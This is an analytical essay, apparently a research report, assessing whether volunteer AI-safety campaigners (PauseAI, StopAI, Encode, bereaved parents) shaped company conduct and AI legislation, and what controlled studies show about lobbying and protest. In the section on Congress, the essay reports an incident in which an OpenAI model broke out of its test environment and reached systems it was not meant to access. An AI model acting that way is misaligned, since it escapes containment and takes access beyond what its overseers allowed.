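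Other chapters have also found it fairly easy to get politicians to listen. A maths teacher with no political connections, who helped found PauseAI Australia, began writing to politicians in early 2025 and sometimes got meetings. An MP's staff told another Australian volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with them. In Tasmania, a single letter led to an offer of a meeting.

Politicians who listened did not necessarily act. Da Rui and Fournes recount that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI at its conference in Brussels but said she needed more public support. Her response suits PauseAI's argument for donations, since the group offers to organise that support. But it also fits what happened in Westminster, where the group got meetings and a debate but no change in the law.

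PauseAI US has taken the same approach on a larger scale. At a conference in Washington in 2026, it arranged meetings with congressional offices for at least 60 volunteers. One participant thought the meetings had gone well but found it hard to be sure, because making visitors feel heard is part of a staffer's job.

### Did the letter change what Google did?

The August letter is the group's best-known achievement. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a report on its safety tests. The company had promised the White House in 2023 it would publish such reports for its most powerful new models, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). PauseAI UK's members emailed their MPs, asking them to sign a protest letter, as *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* describes.

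TIME was the first to report the letter, on 29 August. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a peer who campaigns on digital rights. They said Google's conduct "sets a dangerous precedent" and asked it to clarify its commitment. Other outlets followed, including Fortune, which covered the letter the same day (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

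TIME's article also established that Google had not let the AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. About two months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Miller and his colleagues point out this sequence but don't quite say that the letter caused the change.

The claim passes the first hoop test, because the letter came before the early access. But there are several other plausible explanations.

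The AI Security Institute was already testing models routinely. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, it reports having evaluated more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. It may not have seen all of them before release, but companies were used to dealing with it. Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro may have been a lapse that the company would have corrected anyway.

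Google had also been letting other outsiders test its models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that unnamed evaluators tested a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off, and that at least one had access for more than three weeks. Adding a government tester to an existing procedure would not have been a big step.

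PauseAI was also not the first to complain. Fortune had reported the missing safety report on 9 April, more than four months before the letter. Google therefore had plenty of time before August to decide to handle the next release differently.

Google then revised its own safety rules in September 2025, between the letter and the new model, but the timing probably does little to support PauseAI's case. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows that this was the third version in about sixteen months, after those of May 2024 and February 2025, so Google was probably due to revise the rules anyway. It also seems unlikely that the company drafted the new version in the few weeks after the letter.

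Finally, Gemini 3 Pro belonged to a new generation of models, which gave the institute more reason to ask for early access and Google more reason to agree.

An internal email in which Google's staff worried about the letter would be strong evidence that it influenced the company. It would also help to know whether companies that received no such letter became more open with the institute that autumn. Without such evidence, the most likely account is that the letter made it a little more awkward for Google to skip the institute a second time, but Google would probably have given it early access anyway.

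It is easier to credit the letter with the disclosure. While reporting on the letter, TIME found out that the institute had not tested Gemini 2.5 Pro early, and it might never have asked otherwise. PauseAI UK therefore helped make public a fact that its supporters, MPs and other journalists could use. If the letter also influenced Google's decision, that would count as adoption by a company, but for one model only. Google could decide differently next time, as Equifax eventually did about marketing data.

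### Blockades, arrests and violence

Members of StopAI chained and locked the doors of OpenAI's offices and refused to leave, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). A jury reached its verdict in the case in June 2026. On 14 August, one of the protesters, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher from Berkeley, began a seven-day jail term. She was probably the first person to go to jail for protesting against AI. The same month, police arrested protesters at OpenAI's office in Washington.

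Kaufmyn said she was willing to go to prison to "sound the alarm", and her sentence brought StopAI a second round of publicity long after the blockade. It is hard to find a decision by OpenAI or any government that the blockade changed. The publicity could still have made AI a more prominent issue or affected how people saw the more moderate groups, but one case is not enough to tell whether it did. Controlled studies of disruptive protest are better evidence for that.

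The movement has also had to respond to violence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* discusses a young man's attack on a chief executive and links his motives to the same extinction warnings that many AI safety researchers take seriously. People who work on AI safety condemned the attack, while some opponents of AI outside that community celebrated it. The article quotes one statement that called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for".

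Transformer suggests that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because technical experts raised the alarm before anyone had built a broad political movement to give frightened people something useful to do. PauseAI's leaders make a similar argument for their own work. The argument is plausible, but one attack is not enough to test it, and someone determined to hurt people may not be interested in writing to an MP.

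The groups have tried to distance themselves from violence. Da Rui and Fournes list being associated with violence among the main dangers to PauseAI and say the damage could be catastrophic. Their rule is to break publicly with anyone who advocates it. PauseAI US tells its volunteers to stay non-violent and obey the law scrupulously, and Pull The Plug also describes itself as non-violent. StopAI's blockade was a non-violent crime, so groups that promise to obey the law have to decide whether to distance themselves from StopAI too.

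Organisations with different leaders may still share a reputation. When Da Rui and Fournes appealed for money, they stressed that PauseAI and PauseAI US had different leaders. One reader replied that the public would connect the two as long as they shared a name. Another, a member of the AI safety community, said the head of PauseAI US had repeatedly attacked him and others personally on social media, and that he would not donate to either organisation. An employee of PauseAI US defended telling people that it is wrong to join AI companies, and said the group's priority was now arranging for volunteers to meet congressional offices. Another reader liked much of what the head of PauseAI US had written and was considering a donation. The dispute had no visible effect on policy, but losing potential donors and allies can seriously harm a small group.

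### How big were the protests of 2026?

In February 2026 PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug led a march past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in King's Cross, London. Miller estimated that about 300 people took part, while Pull the Plug estimated 500. Miller said his figure was very uncertain because people came and went and the crowd was too large to see all at once. PauseAI called the march the largest protest so far solely about the risks of AI.

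The marchers agreed on less than the organisers later suggested. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who had marched because of AI's present harms came round to the idea of a pause at a citizens' assembly afterwards. One attendee disagreed, saying that each table of about eight people only listed its worries, that nobody seemed to change their mind, and that the organisers had settled on demanding a pause before the march began. The attendee was also disappointed that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction.

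The groups often have difficulty making their main demand clear because their members join with different concerns. A volunteer at PauseAI Australia estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Those people make a protest larger, but a politician who sees the crowd may reasonably conclude that it wants something other than a treaty.

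Miller also wrote that PauseAI UK's protests were doubling in size roughly every seven months. A reader objected that the February 2025 protest had been smaller than the one before it, and that half of the people at King's Cross belonged to another group. Miller accepted that the figure was very rough. He said he had been busy in early 2025 and had put less work into that protest, and that turnout always depended heavily on the work put into organising. If so, progress in AI is not driving the growth by itself, and PauseAI UK can't count on the growth continuing without more organisers.

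The two also disagreed about how likely it was that the movement would become very large. In one of Miller's scenarios, a serious but limited AI disaster alarms the public, a million people march on Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a global pause. The reader gave a 50 percent chance that the protests would keep doubling, 10 percent that such a disaster would happen in time, and 10 percent that the government would respond:

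0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent

Miller put the chance of the disaster at 30 percent. He also said the last two figures were not independent, since a government would be much more likely to respond after a disaster. If the disaster raised the chance of a response to 50 percent, for example, the result would be 7.5 percent. Both estimates are guesses, but they show how much the plan depends on an event the group does not control.

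A less dramatic version of that event happened in September 2026. Newspapers reported that AI agents had hacked into companies, and a researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days. The group protested outside Downing Street on 15 September.

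That same day Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union conference that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people "at the forefront" of developing AI. She said ministers were ready to work with other countries on public safety. Her speech was closer to PauseAI's position than the group might have hoped a year earlier, but the protest is very unlikely to have caused it. The AI developers' warnings explain both the speech and PauseAI's new supporters. Miller himself said that everything had changed "suddenly last week", after three years of steady campaigning.

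PauseAI's leaders would answer that a group can make use of a crisis only if it exists beforehand. The protests that followed were a first test of whether the groups could make use of one.

Turnout in San Francisco stayed low. About two dozen people came to a Stop the AI Race rally outside a technology conference on 17 September, according to Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026). About the same number stood outside OpenAI's headquarters on 20 October, during a national walkout to "freeze" AI. The walkout's total turnout was larger, because activists also took part in 50 American cities and college campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

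Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had launched in August, organised the walkout. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the small volunteer groups Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race as partners, alongside much larger organisations such as National Nurses United and Public Citizen. If Congress eventually responds to this campaign, it will be difficult to say how much the volunteers contributed.

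The next protests were set for 14 November, four days before President Trump was due in China for a summit where he would meet Xi Jinping. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* advertised a march from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one, to ask the two presidents for a deal to end the AI race. The organisers, who included PauseAI's French chapter and Stop the AI Race, also planned marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington that day. Humans in Control chose the same date but asked its volunteers to give talks in their own towns.

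PauseAI's largest rally so far drew about 1,000 people on 21 November, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion marched from the BBC's London headquarters to Downing Street. Mills and *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026) both put that crowd in the hundreds.

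| Date in 2026 | Protest | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | March through King's Cross, London | About 300, or 500 | PauseAI UK; Pull the Plug |
| 17 September | Stop the AI Race rally, San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October | Walkout outside OpenAI, San Francisco | About two dozen | KQED |
| 21 November | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 | Mills |
| 5 December | March to Downing Street, London | Hundreds | Murden and Mills |

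The November figure is the least reliable of these because Mills does not say who counted the crowd or where the rally took place. If it is right, PauseAI was growing slightly faster than Miller's trend. Doubling every seven months from 300 people in February would give a little over 700 by late November. But the surge of interest in September could easily explain the difference.

The figure also suggests that few supporters turn out. If 20,000 people signed up in September, the least that "tens of thousands" could mean, a rally of 1,000 equaled 5 percent of them. The real share was probably lower, since some of the crowd must have joined before September. Signing up online takes a minute, and many of those people may live far from any protest.

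By early December 2026, none of the groups had won the pause, ban or treaty it wanted. The two dozen people who protested outside OpenAI could not credibly threaten the company's business and had no vote to influence, whereas a group that size can change the outcome of a council meeting.

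## Have volunteers moved any AI law?

State legislatures have passed several AI safety laws since 2025, all much milder than the pause or ban that the protest groups want. Most of the people who pushed for those laws were legislators or staff at professional advocacy organisations. Unpaid people were visibly involved through a student group that later hired staff, testimony from bereaved parents, and a day of phone calls to the US Senate.

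| Bill | Authors | Who pushed for it | Opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Scott Wiener | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode | OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | Scott Wiener | Encode, Economic Security California Action, Secure AI Project | Business and technology trade groups | Signed, September 2025 |
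| RAISE Act, New York | Alex Bores, Andrew Gounardes | Encode, Tech Oversight Project, parents' groups | Software and Information Industry Association, Andreessen Horowitz | Signed in a weaker form, December 2025 |
| SB 243, California | Steve Padilla | Megan Garcia, whose son had died, and child safety advocates | Technology trade groups | Signed, October 2025 |

SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. Wiener weakened it in August 2024, dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to sue before a model had caused harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway, arguing that a law covering only the largest models could give the public false confidence. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* notes the intense pressure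 on him from the industry and prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires much less than the bill he vetoed in 2024. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, but they don't need an outside audit. Newsom had announced a panel of AI experts on the day of the veto, and Wiener rebuilt his bill around the panel's report. Anthropic endorsed the new version. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, so their support cannot explain why only the second became law. The weaker terms and the governor's panel are better explanations, though the sponsors did keep the issue in front of legislators for a second year.

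New York's RAISE Act passed both chambers by large majorities in June 2025. It would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That December, more than 150 parents wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul, asking her to sign it unchanged. She signed it only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban on such releases, cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million and brought the law close to SB 53. The parents did not get the unchanged bill they asked for, though they may have made an outright veto less likely.

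### When did Encode stop being a volunteer group?

Sneha Revanur was 15 when she started the group, then called Encode Justice, in 2020. Californians were about to vote on Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with computerised estimates of how risky it was to release each defendant. Revanur and other students argued that the algorithms would reproduce racial bias. About 56 percent of voters rejected the measure.

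The students probably did not cause that result. The bail industry had forced the vote by collecting signatures before Encode existed, and it then spent millions of dollars campaigning to keep cash bail, which the defeat preserved.

Over the next three years Encode grew into a network of student volunteers in about 30 countries, raised money and hired staff. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, it had paid staff working on legislation, including its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Encode probably changed from a volunteer group to a professional advocacy organisation in 2024, around the time of the SB 1047 campaign. Max Schrems's student group had made the same change in Europe. Encode's share of the credit for SB 53 therefore belongs mostly to professionals, although unpaid teenagers had built the organisation they worked for.

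Encode has since also moved into federal policy. In July 2026, *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, quoted Calvin among the experts assessing a federal bill. He called the bill "meaningfully better" than an earlier draft and said Encode would keep working with its authors.

### What the parents' testimony changed

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on the platform Character.AI. She sued the company that October. Three months later California state senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, and Garcia spoke in support of it in Sacramento. The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, to remind users they know are children that they are talking to a machine, and to report to the state. People harmed by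 a violation can sue.

Garcia probably helped put the issue on California's agenda, since her lawsuit came before SB 243, which dealt with the kind of harm she described. She had less influence over the final wording. Late amendments removed a requirement for outside audits, and Common Sense Media and California's branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children and chatbots the same day he signed SB 243.

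Matthew and Maria Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, died in April 2025. The Raines sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide, and Matthew Raine told senators in Washington about it on 16 September (Woolf, *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*). California's legislature had already passed SB 243, so his testimony cannot have influenced that vote, though news of the lawsuit might have.

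OpenAI's parental controls were more likely a response to the Raines' lawsuit than to the testimony, because the company promised them on 2 September, a week after the Raines sued and two weeks before the hearing. On the morning of the hearing, OpenAI announced that it would also try to estimate users' ages, and the hearing probably affected at least the timing of that announcement. In October, Character.AI said it would stop letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It was facing several lawsuits and a proposed federal ban, so nobody can attribute that decision to one parent's speech.

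These parents were unpaid, but they had lawyers, and advocacy organisations helped them reach legislators. They also had direct evidence of harm, which most volunteers lack. A mother's account of her son's messages was much harder for a legislator to doubt than a forecast about superintelligence.

### The vote of 99–1

While states were writing these laws, the industry was trying to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a huge budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, usually called "the AI moratorium". Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said she had not known the ban was in it. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate if its provisions affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort there, tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband money.

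Opponents organised on the left and the right. Demand Progress, a professional advocacy organisation, brought together more than 140 groups, according to Obsolete. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, and Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* adds 260 state lawmakers. On the morning of 30 June, the ban still seemed likely to pass. Senator Marsha Blackburn, its best-known Republican critic, had just agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of people's likenesses.

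Two efforts to undo that deal overlapped. LawAI, a legal research institute, published an analysis on Sunday night arguing that the exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Advocacy groups passed it to Senate leaders the next day, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. Meanwhile Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, persuaded the broadcaster Steve Bannon to spend his Monday programme attacking the ban. Davis told Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their senators. He also asked the White House to keep President Trump from endorsing the deal.

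Blackburn abandoned the compromise at about 8 p.m. An hour later she filed an amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, to remove the ban entirely. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 at around 4 a.m.

The margin makes opposition look stronger than it was. If every Democrat opposed the ban, four Republicans were enough to defeat it, and Nguyen reports that Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Susan Collins had come out against it by late evening. Most of the other Republicans, including Cruz, switched once the ban was lost and Trump had stayed silent. So only Blackburn's vote, and perhaps Collins's, needs explaining.

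Blackburn said the language could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". Kids and creators fit LawAI's objection, and all three groups fit Davis's complaints. Her office later denied that Bannon had talked her out of the deal, but Jason Van Beek, the Future of Life Institute's chief lobbyist, said events had gone basically as Bannon and Davis described. Van Beek could have claimed credit himself, because his organisation had also campaigned against the ban.

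The callers are the closest thing to volunteers in this episode. If Davis's figure is right and listeners contacted only the 53 Republican senators, each office heard from them about 170 times on average, enough for staff to notice. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* (2025) reports that its members also called. But a residents' committee could not have reproduced this, because Bannon's listeners were the audience of a famous broadcaster and they called while an ally of the president was texting him.

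Few of the senators appeared to base their votes on the risk of extinction. The essay *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB*, whose author worries about catastrophe, complains that Blackburn was concerned with "the wrong threats". The Associated Press article *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) stresses conservatives' distrust of large technology companies and their defence of states' rights.

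### What has happened to preemption since

UnHerd (2025) reports that the ban's supporters tried again that autumn by proposing to attach it to a defence spending bill, and that Trump threatened to sue states that passed their own AI laws. Congress left the ban out of the bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

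The next attempt to override state AI laws offered federal rules in exchange. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Public Knowledge, a professional consumer group, objected that the draft would stop states from passing even light transparency rules. Seven weeks later the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would override state law only on the catastrophic risks it covered, and Public Knowledge then endorsed it.

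Public Knowledge offers one of the clearest cases of advocates changing the text of an AI bill, although the bill has not become law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI* says the sponsors worked with the group on its objections. The text changed on the point the group had raised, which supports that account even though sponsors like to appear responsive. Other organisations had raised the same point, so Public Knowledge shares the credit.

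By December 2026, federal proposals had moved further away from preempting state AI laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them and finds that none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Lead sponsors | Who would test models | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Government could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
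| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the protest groups want, because it would let officials slow development as well as inspect it. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and Maloy is the only Republican among the lead sponsors of the three proposals.

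None of the three is law, and none can have much time left in this Congress, which ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Saxena (2026) reported in September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of those 11 earlier bills had reached the House floor.

### Why did Congress start writing stronger bills?

In 2025 the Senate was deciding whether to let states regulate AI at all. Eighteen months later, members of Congress were proposing federal licences for AI. Volunteers lobbied throughout, but several other things also changed over that period.

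**Security incidents** have the best evidence behind them. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and reached systems it was not supposed to access. On 23 July, members of the House unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down risky models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) links the bill to the incident. The FRONTIER Act appeared the same day, and one of its Republican sponsors, Erin Houchin, cited the escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The incident cannot have put the FRONTIER Act on the agenda, because the draft had been public since June, but it may well have won the bill support, and the stronger proposals came after the incident.

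**Warnings from inside the companies** followed in September. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and nearly 1,400 AI employees signed a letter asking the government to pace automated AI development. On 13 September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that experts and executives were "delivering a clear message". He also wrote that he had been hearing about the threat to humanity for years, so the warnings probably made an already familiar subject more urgent for him. When the SAFE AI Act's sponsors released their outline in November, Beyer gave "recent AI incidents" and experts' warnings as reasons to hurry (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

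At least some citizens were also following the insiders. A woman named Mariah started a petition to Congress on Resistbot, *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, on 10 September. It had 233 signatures, and its case for regulation rests almost entirely on statements by people at AI companies.

**Company leaders** made regulation easier to support by asking for it. Schiff said he was glad that the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation", and some had volunteered to let outsiders monitor them. But companies' support for a law in principle does not explain the strength of these proposals. A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and reported wide criticism from safety advocates.

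Professional advocates had drafts and demands ready when these events made Congress pay attention. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a letter to the Senate from 20 organisations. The organisations asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further. The SAFE AI Act includes binding standards, outside testing of models, and freedom for states. This overlap suggests that the advocates may have influenced the Act, but many people were asking for the same things, and its sponsors may have reached them independently.

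**Industry donors** opposed stronger AI laws. In August 2025 a group that included Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman pledged $200 million to two new super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Woolf reports that they planned to target politicians sceptical of AI in the 2026 midterms. Members of Congress still introduced stronger bills. The money may have made members reluctant to pass them, but most bills in Congress fail without any such campaign. The midterm results may have encouraged the new proposals, since Democrats won control of Congress and all but one of the lead sponsors are Democrats.

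Congress most likely acted when it did because of the incidents and the insiders' warnings, and some of the wording most likely came from professional advocates. Humans in Control, which has volunteer teams, signed the September letter, and PauseAI US had sent volunteers to meet congressional offices earlier in the year. Those meetings may have made some staff more receptive when the incidents happened. None of the sponsors credited a protest or a constituent's visit in their statements, but this is weak evidence against the volunteers' influence, because a politician proposing a law has good reason to cite a hacking incident instead.

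## What do controlled studies show about protest and citizen lobbying?

The volunteers PauseAI US sent to Congress could not easily tell whether their meetings had changed anything, and interviewing the staff afterwards might not have settled it. Campaigners tend to lobby politicians who already seem sympathetic, so a politician who later votes their way might have done so without them.

An experiment avoids this problem by using random selection. Suppose a group picks 100 of a state's 200 legislators at random and writes to them before a vote. The two halves should be about equally conservative, busy and worried about re-election. If 60 of the legislators who got a letter then vote yes, compared with 45 of the others, the letters are the most likely reason for the gap. Researchers can also calculate how often luck alone would produce a gap that large.

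Researchers can only randomise what somebody controls, such as who gets a letter. They can't randomly assign a scandal or a hacking incident, so most of the randomised experiments test one cheap tactic over a few weeks. For protests, researchers have also used natural experiments, in which something nobody controls, such as the weather, determines which groups are compared.

### Emails and phone calls

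In a study published in 2009, the communication researcher Daniel Bergan tested the effect of emails to New Hampshire legislators, working with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces. According to Magee's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2020), the coalition used software to direct its supporters' emails to randomly chosen legislators, who were more likely to side with the coalition in two important votes. Magee describes the sample as the state's 120 legislators, but New Hampshire has 424, so the experiment can have covered only some of them.

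*Writing Your Representatives*, an essay on the cost of such campaigns, puts the effect at 20 percentage points, from an average of three emails per legislator. A footnote gives 12 points, probably taken by mistake from a later study in Michigan. Three emails may be a lot for a New Hampshire representative, who has only about 3,000 constituents. But the true effect is probably smaller than 20 points, because small experiments that find an effect tend to overstate it.

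In the Michigan study, Bergan and Richard Cole tested phone calls in 2011, during a campaign for a bill that would make public schools adopt anti-bullying policies (Bergan, 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill, and connected those who agreed to their legislator's phone line. The target was 22 calls for some of the state's 148 legislators, 33 or 65 for others, and none for the rest. Legislators in the groups that got calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

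Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear so little from voters on most bills that a handful of calls is enough. If so, a group with twenty members in the right district could do as much as a far larger one. But he warns that the effect would presumably be smaller on a well-publicised issue that divides the parties, and AI regulation in 2026 is closer to that than school bullying was in 2011.

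Legislators may also pay less attention to messages now that they are so easy to send. Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* reports that people registered their opinions online more than 170,000 times for 963 New Hampshire House hearings in 2025, an average of 179 per bill. That is far more than the three emails in the earlier experiment, though clicking to register support takes less effort than writing an email. Citizens Count staff had heard legislators say that their colleagues ignored these submissions, but this evidence is anecdotal.

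Members of Congress hear from far more people than state legislators do. Their offices typically received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing the outcome of one vote would take about 17,000 messages in Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million in Congress. The congressional figure is the Michigan figure scaled up by population and then doubled, so it is little more than a guess, but it gives a sense of how hard it is to apply results from a state legislature to Congress.

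### Who gets a meeting

Many groups ask for a meeting before they ask for a vote. In 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal organisation with about 3.5 million members, asked 191 congressional offices to meet around a dozen local members about a bill to ban a chemical. All of these local members had donated to political campaigns. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) randomly chose 64 offices to receive an email that called the visitors "local campaign donors". The email to the other 127 offices called them "local constituents".

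| Who agreed to meet the group | Visitors described as constituents | Visitors described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The percentages in the second row come from only three and eight offices, a small number of meetings, though chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The gap in meetings with the members themselves could more easily be due to chance.

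Donors were only slightly more likely than ordinary constituents to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. Ordinary constituents usually met local or junior staff. Kalla and Broockman stress that these donors were not rich people whom the offices already knew, so they think large donors would do even better. However, all the offices belonged to one party, and the emails did not say who had received the visitors' donations.

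The study also could not establish whether meeting with a more senior official helped. Only nine legislators became cosponsors during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and some of them had never answered the request for a meeting. The experiment therefore measured only access to officials, not any greater form of influence.

Race also affects whether legislators reply. Magee describes an experiment in which Butler and Broockman emailed state legislators 4,859 requests for help registering to vote. Legislators answered 60.5 percent of those signed Jake Mueller and 55.3 percent of those signed DeShawn Jackson. A group whose members mostly have names like Jake Mueller may get a friendlier reception than its argument deserves.

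### A citizen with expert knowledge

Volunteers often hope to persuade by knowing more about a subject than the people voting on it. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested this in a southern state in 2016. Their volunteer was a disabled veteran who had once interned in the legislature and still attended its meetings. He was randomly assigned 24 legislators to brief in person on bills to help veterans, and he met with 22 of them.

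The briefings made no detectable difference. Legislators publicly backed 13.5 percent of the bills discussed in the briefings, compared with 16.3 percent in the control group. Three further experiments with professional lobbyists in a northern state, on college funding, also found no detectable effect. These were weaker tests, because they relied on emails and letters and measured whether legislators tweeted their support, which hardly any did.

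One of the legislature's own staffers gave the same briefings to other legislators, who backed 26.7 percent of the bills. Part of that difference arose because the lottery happened to assign the staffer more popular bills. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimate that the staffer raised support by about 4 percentage points.

Legislators seem to have discounted the same facts when they came from someone who wanted a particular result. This can be consistent with the Michigan study, because legislators learn what a voter wants from a constituent's phone call and what a bill would do from a briefing. Camp and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yan that fits this explanation. Calls from an interest group's staff had no effect on state legislators, but there was some evidence that constituents' calls did. One or two contacts are also a poor test of the kind of relationship PauseAI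 UK has tried to build with a few MPs over several months.

### Organising a whole town

The experiment closest to a local volunteer campaign was about teenage drinking. Alexander Wagenaar and colleagues randomly chose which of 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin would get organisers. According to Magee, the organisers held 1,518 one-to-one meetings over two and a half years. They recruited 2,415 residents, 141 of whom met monthly to lead the work. The residents pressed police, shops and event organisers to make it harder for young people to get alcohol.

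The campaigns changed what those institutions did, and shops became less likely to sell alcohol to young people. A later trial in five Cherokee Nation communities in Oklahoma found that alcohol purchases by young-looking buyers fell by 18 percentage points. These trials traced the campaigns' influence through to real-world effects, which the studies of legislators did not attempt to do.

The study compares towns rather than individual residents, and with only 15 towns, chance could easily have affected the results. Magee also leads an education advocacy organisation and so has an interest in favourable findings about organising. Few people will openly defend selling beer to 16-year-olds, so the organisers probably met less resistance than Oakland's volunteers did from the police.

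### Using rain to measure a protest

On 15 April 2009, the tax filing deadline, between 440,000 and 810,000 people joined rallies across the United States held by the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Researchers cannot randomly assign some towns to hold larger demonstrations, but the weather that day created similar variation, with larger rallies where it stayed dry. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared 588 counties where it rained with 2,170 where it did not.

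Simply comparing large and small rallies would have been misleading, because a very conservative county will have both a larger rally and more Republican votes. The argument for using rain instead has four steps.

1. Rain keeps people at home. A rainy day cut the share of a county's population that protested by 0.082 percentage points, about half the average turnout.
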